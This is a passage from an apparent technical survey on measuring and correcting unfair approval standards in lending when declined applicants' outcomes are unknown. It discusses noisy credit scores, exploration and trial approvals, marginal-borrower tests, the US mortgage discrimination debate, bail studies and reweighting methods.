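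Declined mortgage applicants have no mortgage repayment record, so the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years of applying. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan or card. Default on these debts is an imperfect stand-in for mortgage default, but the data cover nearly everyone the lenders turned down.

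They then used the AUC to measure the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. The AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for those with higher incomes.

A better model would not close these gaps. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables from their credit reports. Fitting a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, made almost no difference. The contents of the credit files mattered much more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts.

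Differences in the amount of credit history on file, types of account and past defaults together explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default and may reflect less stable incomes. Past denials of credit can account for only part of the gap, because unstable incomes and old defaults need not be related to those denials.

A less accurate score can lower a group's approval rate even if the lender is impartial. When a score is noisy, a sensible lender relies less on it and more on the average for similar applicants. Suppose an applicant's score indicates an 80% chance of repaying, the average for similar applicants is 50%, and the cutoff is 70%. If the lender gives the score a weight of 0.8, its estimate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, and it approves the loan. If the score is noisier and gets a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 65%,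 and the lender declines. When the average is above the cutoff, noise raises the approval rate instead, because the lender fails to detect some of the bad risks.

Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending along these lines. To estimate it, they needed to know how often borrowers who barely qualified defaulted. They used the exams that US regulators periodically conduct under the Community Reinvestment Act to check whether banks serve their local communities. Banks tend to lend more freely in lower-income areas shortly before an exam, and the extra loans show how marginal applicants perform.

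The estimated standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than 50% of other applicants. Blattner and Nelson calculated that if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's and nothing else changed, the minority approval rate would rise by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving good risks whom lenders now turn down by mistake.

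The paper's abstract reports that the approval gap would narrow by about half for disadvantaged groups in general, but the gap for low-income applicants would narrow by only 0.8 points. More precise scores would also expose bad risks whom lenders now approve by mistake. The estimates for low-income applicants are also less certain, because the exams had a weaker measurable effect on lending to them.

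Marginal minority borrowers defaulted 6.9% of the time, and other marginal borrowers 6.3%. These rates are close, so they are not evidence that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. Noisy scores could therefore sustain a large gap in approvals even without disparate benefit of the doubt.

Blattner and Nelson suggest that unequal access to credit may perpetuate itself by producing unequal credit records, which lead to unequal access again. They call this "credit score hysteresis." Their estimates support the second step, from poor records to fewer approvals. They did not follow declined applicants to see how much a denial thins a credit file, so the size of the full feedback effect remains unknown. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports that the gap in average credit scores between white and Black Americans is 97 points at age 30 and 92 points at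 age 60. The gap persists but doesn't widen with age, as it might if each denial made the next one more likely.

### Tracking fairness from one round to the next

Valdrighi and colleagues show why a lender may not break the cycle even if it measures fairness in each round and corrects any gap it finds. The equal-opportunity gap among approved people is always zero, as noted earlier, and their Proposition 3.1 shows that a zero gap among approved people does not prove fairness under two other measures either. One of these is qualification parity, which holds when the same share of each group would repay. It is useful over time because lending can change people's finances.

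Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group C, so 50% of A's applicants and 40% of C's would repay. If the lender approves people in A whose chances are above 0.4 and people in C whose chances are above 0.6, 70% of the borrowers in each group repay. The measured gap is zero, although the gap among all applicants is ten points and the lender is holding C to a stricter standard. An algorithm that learns to minimize the measured gap could arrive at this policy.

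Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions can also distort the measured gap, as noted earlier, and Theorem 3.2 gives the size of the error. For qualification parity,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender declines, and ε is the amount by which the model overstates the repayment rate of those declined applicants. The subscripts stand for the two groups.

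In the example where everyone looked alike, the model overstated the chances of declined applicants by 50 points in both A and B. The lender declined 60% of A and 80% of B, so it overestimated the groups' repayment rates by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It would conclude that B's applicants were ten points more likely to repay, when there was no difference. The same prediction error distorts the estimate more in the group with more rejections. For equal opportunity, the product rε distorts each group's true positive rate in a similar way, though the formula is more complicated.

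The theorem suggests that the lender can either improve its predictions for declined applicants or decline fewer people in the groups where its predictions are poor. Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm, SELLF, that does both. It penalizes a policy for declining people who look very different from anyone whom earlier policies approved, which encourages the lender to approve applicants whose risk is uncertain and learn from the results.

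They tested SELLF in a simulated lending market with starting conditions based on real credit scores. Applicants have a score from 1 to 10, which goes up by one when they repay a loan and down by one when they default. If the lender declines them, the score stays the same. A default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. Each lender starts with 1,000 units of money and makes 10,000 decisions.

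| Lending policy | Gap in true positive rates | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods that use approved borrowers only | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method that can see everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, but declining anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval | 0.05 | 1,326 |

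The methods that measured fairness among approved borrowers did little or no better than ignoring fairness, as Proposition 3.1 would suggest. SELLF nearly eliminated the gap, but its profit was about 40% of what the profit-maximizing lender made. (The paper's text puts SELLF's gap at 0.05, not the 0.03 in its table, which would still match the method that sees every outcome.)

The other two simulations gave less clear results. In one based on bail decisions, SELLF's gap in accuracy between groups was 0.05, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for the other methods. In the other, based on a Brazilian school exam, no method got the gap in pass rates below 0.12.

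These tests used simulated people who follow simple rules. Each algorithm trained on 500,000 simulated steps before the test began. A real lender could not copy this procedure directly, because many of the algorithm's early decisions would be experiments on actual applicants.

### Approving some applicants at random

A trial approval is a loan to someone the model would decline, made partly to learn whether they repay. The simplest method is to choose these people at random. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can find the best policy if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, however small. The chances can differ between applicants, as long as the lender knows what they were and can weight the results to match. If it approved one in ten applicants of one type, each of those borrowers counts as ten applicants.

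In the earlier example, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, the old cutoffs were 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and each applicant's score equals their true chance of repaying. Suppose the lender now also approves a random 10% of the people below each cutoff.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers among the usual approvals | 320 | 180 |
| Trial loans | 60 | 80 |
| Trial borrowers who repay | 18 | 32 |
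| Estimated repayers below the cutoff | 180 | 320 |
| Estimated share of all repayers whom the old policy approved | 64% | 36% |

On average, the trial produces correct estimates, which the lender could not have got from its usual borrowers. It shows how many good applicants the old policy missed, and that it missed far more of them in B. The lender could use the same weights to set new cutoffs that satisfy equal opportunity among applicants, and so avoid residual unfairness.

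The trial is expensive, though, because 90 of the 140 borrowers default. The lender could cut the cost by testing only people in B with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, whom it would have approved if they were in A. Approving 10% of them would mean 20 loans, and about 14 borrowers would repay. But the estimated repayment rate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the lender would need several rounds to be confident in it. It would also learn nothing about people with scores below 0.6.

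Monedo ran a real trial of this kind in Spain, with the 1,967 random approvals described earlier. At the rates Kozodoi and colleagues reported, about 530 more people fell at least three months behind on their payments than would have with the same number of ordinary loans, but Monedo got a sample on which it could test any credit model fairly.

A lender may not want to use a lottery for everyone. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that randomly refusing a loan to someone the model predicts will repay seems wasteful and open to challenge. They propose a "semi-logistic" policy, which approves everyone above the cutoff and gives people below it a chance of approval that shrinks as their score falls.

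They tested their policies on records of people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The simulated decision was whether to release someone, and the outcome was rearrest within two years. A fixed cutoff did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. By the 100th of 200 rounds, they had also made up for their early losses. They consistently produced a smaller gap in release rates between white people and others, even though they had no fairness requirement. The simulation treated the COMPAS records as complete and accurate, although earlier decisions had probably shaped them.

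### Favouring uncertain cases

Random trials give many loans to people the lender already knows enough about. The lender could instead favour applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Suppose it estimates that one type of applicant has a 68% chance of repaying, give or take two points, and another has a 65% chance, give or take ten. The first type might repay up to 70% of the time and the second up to 75%. The upper confidence bound rule ranks applicants by these optimistic figures, so the second type would be chosen, which in effect gives the benefit of the doubt to the people the lender has the least data about. As outcomes come in, the margin of error shrinks and this advantage disappears.

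Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) applied this idea to job applications for professional roles at a Fortune 500 company. Their algorithm chose whom to interview partly by each applicant's "statistical upside potential". *Hiring as Exploration* reports that the algorithm selected candidates who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those selected under the company's existing practice. A conventional model trained only to predict success also raised the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, whose share of interviews fell below 5%.

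The company had no outcomes for people it didn't interview, so when the algorithm chose one of them, the researchers had to estimate the outcome, partly from similar applicants who did get an interview. The measure of quality is also a decision by the same company. If its interviewers were biased, an algorithm that predicts their choices would learn that bias, as in the earlier cases where the label contained the decision. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that exploration can widen the pool with little loss to the employer than for the claim that it finds the best workers. Using simulated data, Li and colleagues also found that the exploring algorithm learned faster when applicant quality changed over time.

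The rule works better when the lender is unsure because it has seen few people like the applicant, since each new loan makes it more certain about the next such person. When the lender is unsure because the applicant's own file is thin, a loan adds to that file but makes the next applicant with a thin file no easier to judge. Exploration can correct a model that underrates a group, but it can remove the noise that Blattner and Nelson measured only one borrower at a time.

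### Who bears the cost

A lender that experiments pays for the defaults, but if it reports the repayments to a credit bureau, its competitors can use them to win over the good borrowers it discovered. The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model face the same problem, since each hires only one worker and so gains nothing from an experiment that informs the others.

The proposed solution is a public subsidy that pays firms the difference between the optimistic estimate of a worker's skill (the upper confidence bound) and the ordinary one, which makes it worthwhile to hire based on the optimistic estimate. A better version ends the subsidy once there is enough data for normal hiring to keep correcting itself. It prevents permanent exclusion just as reliably, and its total cost stays almost flat as the number of hires grows.

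They also studied the Rooney Rule, a policy from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. A good interview can outweigh a low prediction, so firms start to hire minority candidates and learn about the group. But if most candidates come from the majority, the rule will often displace a stronger majority candidate from the interview list. In the simulations, a permanent rule led to more lost skill than no rule. Dropping it after the first 100 of 1,000 hires gave better and fairer results than no rule.

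Trial approvals can also harm the borrowers who default. In the trial with groups A and B, 48 of the 80 trial borrowers in B default and may end up with debts and a damaged credit record, which can make it harder for them to show later that they have become good risks. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores had an AUC of only 0.72 for people with a serious past default, no better than for people with one or two accounts. The other 32 get loans that they were always able to repay but would otherwise have been refused.

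A trial that covers everyone below the cutoff most affects the group that the lender used to screen most harshly, because more of its members are below it. Group B has 80 of the 140 trial loans and 48 of the 90 defaults. Most of the people who take this risk don't benefit from what the lender learns, since a better model helps later applicants. Limiting the trial to applicants close to the cutoff reduces the harm. In groups D and E, the lender loses an average of 5 per loan in the 65% band and 25 per loan in the 45% band, where more than half of the borrowers default.

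In other settings, the risk can fall on the public. Some defendants released at random would go on to commit crimes, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe release by coin flip as unethical. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that learning from live decisions may be infeasible where the stakes are high. They suggest adapting their method to historical records, which would require no new approvals.

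## How to test whether past approvals were unequal

A lender has to find out whether its approval standards were unequal before it corrects for them. Average repayment rates can't show this because they also depend on how far each group's borrowers were above the approval cutoff, a problem called inframarginality. Gary Becker, the economist who introduced the idea of taste-based discrimination, suggested comparing marginal borrowers, the people who only just got a loan. If a lender demands more from one group, that group's marginal borrowers should repay more often, or earn the lender more, than those in other groups.

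### Average and marginal borrowers

In the running example, the lender approves people in groups A and C if their chance of repaying is above 0.6, and people in group B if it is above 0.8. A marginal borrower's chance is right at the cutoff, so the repayment rate of a group's marginal borrowers shows which cutoff the lender used for that group. The last row of the table shows what happens if the lender raises C's cutoff to 0.7.

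| Group | Cutoff | Average repayment rate | Marginal repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80% | 60% |
| B | 0.8 | 90% | 80% |
| C | 0.6 | 70% | 60% |
| C, with a higher cutoff | 0.7 | 75% | 70% |

The marginal rates show that C faces the same standard as A with a cutoff of 0.6 and a stricter one with a cutoff of 0.7. Average repayment wrongly makes the lender seem lenient towards C in both rows.

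Average repayment rates can still help reveal a stricter standard when approval rates also suggest one. Gaebler and Goel prove that a group with both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate faced a stricter standard, under one condition. The proportion of applicants who belong to a given group must not switch between rising and falling as one moves from riskier to safer applicants. Group B has half as many loans as A and a repayment rate ten percentage points higher, so the test correctly detects the stricter standard. C has fewer loans than A but worse repayment, so the test is inconclusive.

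Comparing marginal borrowers would give an answer for C, but an analyst has to identify them first. If the lender used a recorded score, they are the borrowers just above the cutoff. If loan officers decided, the file may not show how close an officer came to declining the loan. Economists argued over this problem in the 1990s while studying whether US mortgage lenders were discriminating.

### The dispute over US mortgages

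Data released in October 1991 showed that US lenders were two to three times as likely to deny a mortgage to Black and Hispanic applicants as to white applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit histories and other facts they considered. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked local lenders 38 further questions about every 1990 application for a conventional mortgage from Black and Hispanic people, and about 3,300 randomly chosen applications from white people that year.

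Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, analysed the answers. Lenders had denied 28.1% of the Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3% of the white applicants. Much of the gap came from differences in debts, credit histories, down payments and types of property. But if lenders had treated the minority applicants like white applicants with the same characteristics, they would have denied 20.2% of them, which left 7.9 percentage points of the gap unexplained. Munnell and colleagues published a revised version in the *American Economic Review* in 1996.

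The study also describes how the gap arose. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished credentials, but fewer than one in five borrowers of any race had no blemish. More than half of the applications exceeded a standard guideline for housing costs or total debt. Officers could excuse such a flaw if they saw a "compensating factor", such as substantial savings or a good explanation for a missed payment. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders seemed "more willing to overlook flaws for white applicants than for minority applicants". Kallus and Zhou named this pattern disparate benefit of the doubt 26 years later. Munnell and colleagues inferred it from who got loans, though, and officers may have known things about the applicants that the 38 questions missed.

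Critics, including Becker, replied that defaults would be better evidence. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who got loans should default less. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues tested this in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (1996), using nearly 220,000 mortgages from 1987 to 1989. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insured these loans, which mostly went to fairly risky borrowers.

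The researchers compared borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. They assumed that lenders also used unrecorded information, and that this information was equally favourable on average for applicants of every race. If lenders held Black applicants to a stricter standard, the Black applicants they approved would default less often than white borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, as in bias reversal.

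Instead, they found that 9.0% of Black borrowers with loans from 1987 had defaulted by early 1993, compared with 4.3% of white borrowers. After the researchers accounted for other characteristics, Black borrowers' default rate was still about two percentage points higher. They concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread racial bias, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the work as a challenge to claims of bias in lending.

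Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, accepted the default figures but rejected the conclusion, because the study measured average borrowers, not marginal ones. If Black applicants were less creditworthy on average, those who got loans could default more often even when lenders held them to a stricter standard, as C's borrowers do when the lender raises C's cutoff to 0.7. Quigley argued that the higher default rate was consistent with a stricter, equal or looser standard for Black applicants.

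Comparing borrowers with the same recorded characteristics weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Black and white borrowers with the same records may still differ in other ways, such as how much their families could help in a crisis. The FHA data also lacked credit histories. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this omission could have inflated the measured effect of being Black on default by as much as 40%, but not enough to change its direction.

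Tootell, one of the Boston researchers, had raised a different objection in 1993. Suppose the records contain everything the lender knew, so that each applicant's score equals their true chance of repaying. Borrowers with a score of 0.9 then repay 90% of the time in both A and B. An analyst who compares borrowers with the same score will find no difference between the groups, even though the lender's cutoff was 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The stricter cutoff only affected B's applicants with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and they have no repayment records because they never got loans.

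So a default study that controls for recorded characteristics can detect a stricter standard only if lenders also used unrecorded information. A denial study works best in the opposite case, when the analyst has everything the lender knew, because different decisions for otherwise identical applicants then show directly that the standards differed. If lenders knew more, the analyst may mistake a legitimate reason for discrimination.

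Berkovec and colleagues point out that missing information probably biases denial studies and default studies in opposite directions. If minority applicants are also riskier in ways the data don't show, a denial study will exaggerate discrimination and a default study will tend to hide it. The Boston and FHA results could therefore both describe the data accurately without settling whether lenders discriminated. *Can Studies of Application Denials and Mortgage Defaults Uncover Taste Based Discrimination* later called the debate misdirected and judged denials to be only marginally better evidence than defaults.

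### Chance assignment to lenient and strict officers

If a lender assigns applications to officers at random, an analyst can measure how marginal borrowers perform without identifying them. Suppose the lender has two officers, and each reviews 1,000 randomly assigned applicants from every group. One is slightly lenient, with cutoffs of 0.56 for A and C and 0.76 for B. The other is slightly strict, with cutoffs of 0.64 for A and C and 0.84 for B. Because the two officers see similar applicants, the lenient officer's extra loans must have gone to people near the margin.

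| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans by the lenient officer | 440 | 240 | 300 |
| Loans by the strict officer | 360 | 160 | 200 |
| Extra loans | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Extra loans repaid | 48 | 64 | 60 |
| Repayment rate of the extra loans | 60% | 80% | 60% |

These are the marginal repayment rates from the earlier table. The analyst needs only the number of loans each officer made and the number repaid, so it doesn't matter that declined applicants have no outcomes or that the officers used unrecorded information.

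Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, applied this idea to a British lender whose loans to first-time borrowers averaged about £290, at annual interest rates of more than 600%. Receptionists used a blind rotation to assign each new applicant to a loan examiner, who approved or declined the application on the spot. The data covered 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners. Applicants assigned to the most lenient examiner were 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan than those assigned to the strictest.

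The researchers measured the long-run profit from each person as everything the person paid the company minus everything it lent them, including later loans. Marginal immigrants brought in £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, and marginal older applicants £347 more than marginal younger ones. The difference between women and men was not significant. Comparing average borrowers would have suggested much smaller gaps.

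By Becker's test, the examiners held immigrants and older people to a stricter standard, but prejudice doesn't seem to be the reason. Examiners earned bonuses for making loans and lost money if borrowers defaulted within the first few months. Most left within six months, and they earned nothing for long-run profits, which depended heavily on customers who borrowed again over the next year or two. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test with early defaults as the outcome, they found no bias against either group. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other customers who were equally profitable in the long run, so examiners who tried to avoid early defaults turned away too many of them.

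The same approvals can therefore be equal when judged by one outcome and unequal when judged by another. For this company, a model trained to predict early default might show little distortion between the groups, while a model trained to predict long-run profit could overrate immigrants and older applicants, as in bias reversal.

The test relies on several assumptions:

- **Assignment:** Chance must decide who gets which examiner, and the examiner must affect profits only through the decision to lend. This is plausible here because examiners couldn't change the amount, interest rate or length of a loan.
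- **Consistent ranking:** A lenient examiner must approve everyone whom a stricter one would approve. If one examiner trusts people with steady jobs and another trusts people with savings, the difference between their results no longer isolates marginal borrowers.
- **Comparable averages:** The estimate is an average over many examiners, and each examiner must count equally towards the result for both groups. Dobbie and colleagues found that these weights were very similar across groups.

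The company assigned immigrants only to examiners of the same background, while native-born applicants could get any examiner, so some of the gap between the two groups could come from differences between examiners. The researchers also couldn't measure what it cost to serve each customer. If immigrants cost more to serve, the profit gap would be smaller than £570, though Dobbie and colleagues consider the gap too large for costs to explain.

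### Unequal treatment under a single standard

Becker's test would show no bias against group C, because C's marginal borrowers repay as often as A's. But the lender approves 64% of the people in A who would repay and only 44% of those in C. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) developed a measure that includes such disparities. They call it disparate impact, after the legal doctrine on practices that harm a protected group without enough justification, regardless of intent.

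For lending, their measure would compare approval rates among people who would have the same outcome:

Δ = (gap among people who would repay) × P(Y = 1) + (gap among people who would default) × P(Y = 0).

Each gap is one group's approval rate minus the other's, and the probabilities refer to all applicants from both groups. The measure requires an estimate of how many people in each group would repay, including those the lender declined. If an officer approved everyone, that officer's loans would show this directly. Otherwise, an analyst can compare officers who approve different shares of similar applicants and extrapolate to a 100% approval rate.

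In group A, an officer who approves 40% of applicants sees 80% of the loans repaid. An officer who approves 50% sees 75% repaid, and one who approves 60% sees 70% repaid. If this trend continues in a straight line, an officer who approved everyone would see 50% repaid, which is the true figure. The same method gives the true figure of 40% for group C. The analyst can compare the lender's records with these rates.

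| | Group A | Group C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 64% | 44% | 20 points |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 16% | 12.5% | 3.5 points |

Across the two groups, 45% of applicants would repay, so Δ = 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 3.5, or about 11 points. Nearly three quarters of the 15-point gap in approvals is disparate impact, even though the lender used the same cutoff for everyone. This disparate impact arises because a larger share of C's repayers have a chance of repaying below 0.6, and the lender can't tell which applicants below the cutoff will repay.

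Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. A rotating schedule assigned the cases to 268 judges, who varied in how many defendants they released. The researchers measured misconduct before trial, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest. They extended the trend across judges in a straight line to a hypothetical judge who released everyone, and estimated misconduct rates of 34% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants.

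Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants whose cases came up in the same court at about the same time. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, was disparate impact, and the rest reflected the difference in misconduct risk. The researchers also estimated that at least 87% of the judges treated Black defendants worse than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

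These figures don't measure how much of the gap came from a stricter standard, since a single standard can also produce disparate impact. To separate the causes, Arnold and colleagues built a model of how judges decide, which required further assumptions. The results suggested that judges were biased against Black defendants at the margin and that they also responded to real differences in average risk. Becker's test would detect only the bias at the margin.

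Unlike the test for marginal borrowers, the main estimate doesn't assume that lenient judges would release everyone whom stricter ones would. But it does assume that the line stays accurate beyond the release rates of the most lenient judges. Judges released 73% of defendants on average, and several released many more, so the line didn't have to extend very far. For a lender whose officers all approve between 20% and 40% of applicants, it would have to extend much further, and the estimate would be much less reliable.

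The estimate also depends on what judges are supposed to prevent. New York law required them to consider only whether a defendant would miss court, but the main measure of misconduct also included new arrests. The results held under other definitions of misconduct. Arrests may themselves reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes such differences as given.

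The same team tested an algorithm on these cases in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). They trained a model on released defendants to predict misconduct without using race. They then set its cutoff to release as many people as the judges did. The model recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the total. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk assessment tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

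The researchers also calculated the gap using only the defendants whom judges had released, as an analyst without this method might. The result was 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes had little effect on the measured gap in this case, perhaps because judges had released nearly three quarters of defendants. A lender that declines most of its applicants can't assume its error would be as small.

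The result also depends on the fairness criterion. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the algorithm's racial gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Equal opportunity applies only to this group, so testing that criterion alone might not have detected a problem. The disparity was clear among defendants who would have committed misconduct, where the algorithm was more lenient with white defendants.

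### Comparing returns at an automated lender

Tests that compare lenient and strict officers don't work on a lender whose software makes every decision, because the software gives identical applications the same result. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* instead tested whether a fintech platform's prices matched its borrowers' risks. If a lender sets interest rates accurately, riskier borrowers pay more and the lender should earn about the same return on everyone. So the average return should be equal across groups even if some groups are riskier, which avoids the problem of inframarginality.

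The auditors calculated the annual return on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, using the size and timing of every payment. The platform earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers paid higher interest than white borrowers on average (20.2% compared with 19.4%), but not enough to make up for their higher default rate. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men got favourable prices and women got unfavourable ones.

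The platform's own target returns were relatively high for Black borrowers and men, so the gaps aren't explained by a cautious lender aiming for lower returns on safer borrowers, which could produce unequal returns without discrimination. To test whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around, the auditors estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. They found a similar pattern.

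The more likely explanation is miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates didn't match actual ones. The platform withheld its risk score, so the auditors built their own model from the same inputs, which excluded race and sex. The model's predictions were about right for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's own score probably had the same errors, because among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

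Adding race and sex to the model corrected these errors. The auditors estimate that a lender using the corrected model would lower its approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants, raise it by 1.5 points for women, and charge Black borrowers 0.8 points more interest. They present this only as an illustration, because US law would not permit such a model.

The platform had inferred borrowers' race and sex from their names, and errors in these estimates may have made the racial gaps look smaller than they were. The audit also covered only one platform, and other lenders may show a different pattern. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) found that US lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers 0.079 percentage points more than others on home-purchase mortgages, after accounting for credit risk. The extra charge was about 40%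 smaller at fintech lenders.

### What funded loans reveal about declined applicants

The audit of the fintech platform tests the prices of loans people received, and its authors say it can't test approvals. A lender could turn away a random share of minority applicants, offer fair prices to the rest, and still earn equal returns across groups.

The miscalibration finding doesn't reveal the approval standard either. As in the earlier result for FHA mortgages, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. But the platform's software made every approval, and the auditors had all of its inputs. Tootell showed that in this situation, comparing borrowers with the same characteristics can't detect a stricter standard for one group, so the higher default rate doesn't rule out a stricter standard for Black applicants.

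The estimated changes in approvals are also less certain than the measured returns, because the auditors had repayment records only for funded loans and had to extrapolate to applicants the platform declined.

An automated lender knows every applicant's score, so it could run Becker's test on itself by comparing the returns on borrowers from each group who scored just above its approval cutoff. The test wouldn't show how many good applicants lie further below the cutoff, which the lender could learn only from trial approvals or by extrapolating.

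## Correcting a model with the records already held

A lender that discovers unequal standards can run trial approvals and wait for the results, but it may want to correct its model sooner. Several methods use only the data it already has, usually everyone's applications and the borrowers' repayment records. These methods can't recover the missing outcomes of declined applicants, so each relies on an assumption about those applicants instead. The first methods below assume that the records contain all the relevant information the lender used. Later ones allow for unrecorded information, and the last makes almost no assumptions.

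### Giving more weight to unlikely approvals

Reweighting uses the same arithmetic as trial approvals, where each borrower counts for more if people of that type were less likely to get a loan. The difference is that the lender has to estimate the chances of approval instead of choosing them. In the notation of Kallus and Zhou, each past borrower gets the weight

w(X, A) = P(T = 1 | X, A) / P(Z = 1 | X, A).

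When the target population is all applicants, the top of the fraction is 1, so the weight is one divided by the chance of approval. Proposition 6 in Kallus and Zhou then gives the true positive rate among applicants as

(weight of the group's known repayers whom the new model approves) / (weight of all the group's known repayers).

The lender sets its cutoffs using these weighted rates instead of the raw ones. The same calculation with defaulters instead of repayers gives the false positive rate. Only the relative sizes of the weights within a group matter, because any common factor cancels.

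In an example with two new groups, F and G, applicants with strong files repay 80% of the time and those with weak files 40%. Within each group, the lender chose at random whom to approve among applicants with the same type of file, but it rarely approved applicants from G with weak files.

| | F, strong file | F, weak file | G, strong file | G, weak file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
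| Chance of approval | 80% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Known repayers | 320 | 120 | 320 | 40 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted repayers | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

Suppose a new model approves only strong files. It approves 73% of known repayers in F and 89% in G, so it seems to favour G, the group that the lender screened more harshly. Applying the weights gives the correct rate, which is 67% in both groups.

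A lender that kept all its applications can estimate the chances of approval with an ordinary model, such as a logistic regression that predicts past approvals from the recorded features. Police stops have no such records, so Kallus and Zhou used census data for them.

Large weights make the results noisier. A standard formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *The price of a weak shadow variable* also uses, measures the loss:

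effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

F's 440 known repayers give estimates as precise as 432 equally weighted ones would, but G's 360 are equivalent to only 240, because 40 people with weak files stand for 200. Analysts often cap the weights to limit this noise, and Kallus and Zhou capped theirs at 10 for the police data, but a cap brings back some of the bias. If G's weak files had a 2% chance of approval, the lender would know of about four repayers with weak files, and each would need a weight of 50. With a cap of 10, they would stand for 40 people instead of 200, and the new model would seem to approve 91% of G's repayers.

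The method also assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Suppose officers had used interviews to pick the best of G's weak files, so that 80 of the 100 borrowers repaid instead of 40. The weights would turn those 80 into 400 repayers, twice the true number.

### Why weights can't repair a hard cutoff

In the running example, the lender approved everyone above 0.6 in group A and everyone above 0.8 in group B. Every borrower had a 100% chance of approval, so every weight is 1. The weighted rates therefore equal the raw ones, so the lender chooses the same cutoffs as before and the 25-point gap among would-be repayers remains.

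People below the old cutoffs had no chance of approval, so their weight would be one divided by zero, and none of them has a repayment record to weight. The lender turned away 320 people in B who would have repaid. They are unlike anyone in B's repayment records, so no reweighting of those records can represent them.

Reweighting did work in Kallus and Zhou's loan simulation, but every applicant in that simulation had some chance of getting a loan. Statisticians call this condition "positivity" or "overlap", and a lender that strictly follows a score violates it. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, point out that, paradoxically, perfect knowledge of the old approval rule makes the correction impossible. Reweighting works best for lenders whose past decisions were somewhat erratic.

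### Filling in the missing outcomes

Credit modellers have worked on the problem of declined applicants for decades under the name "reject inference". Reweighting is one of their techniques, and they often call it "augmentation", but some also use that word for adding declined applicants to the data with made-up outcomes.

The simplest way to make up the outcomes is extrapolation. The lender trains a model on its borrowers and uses it to predict the chance of repayment for everyone it declined. It can then estimate a group's true positive rate, using a formula that Coston and colleagues derive, as

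(sum of the predicted chances of the people approved) / (sum of the predicted chances of all applicants).

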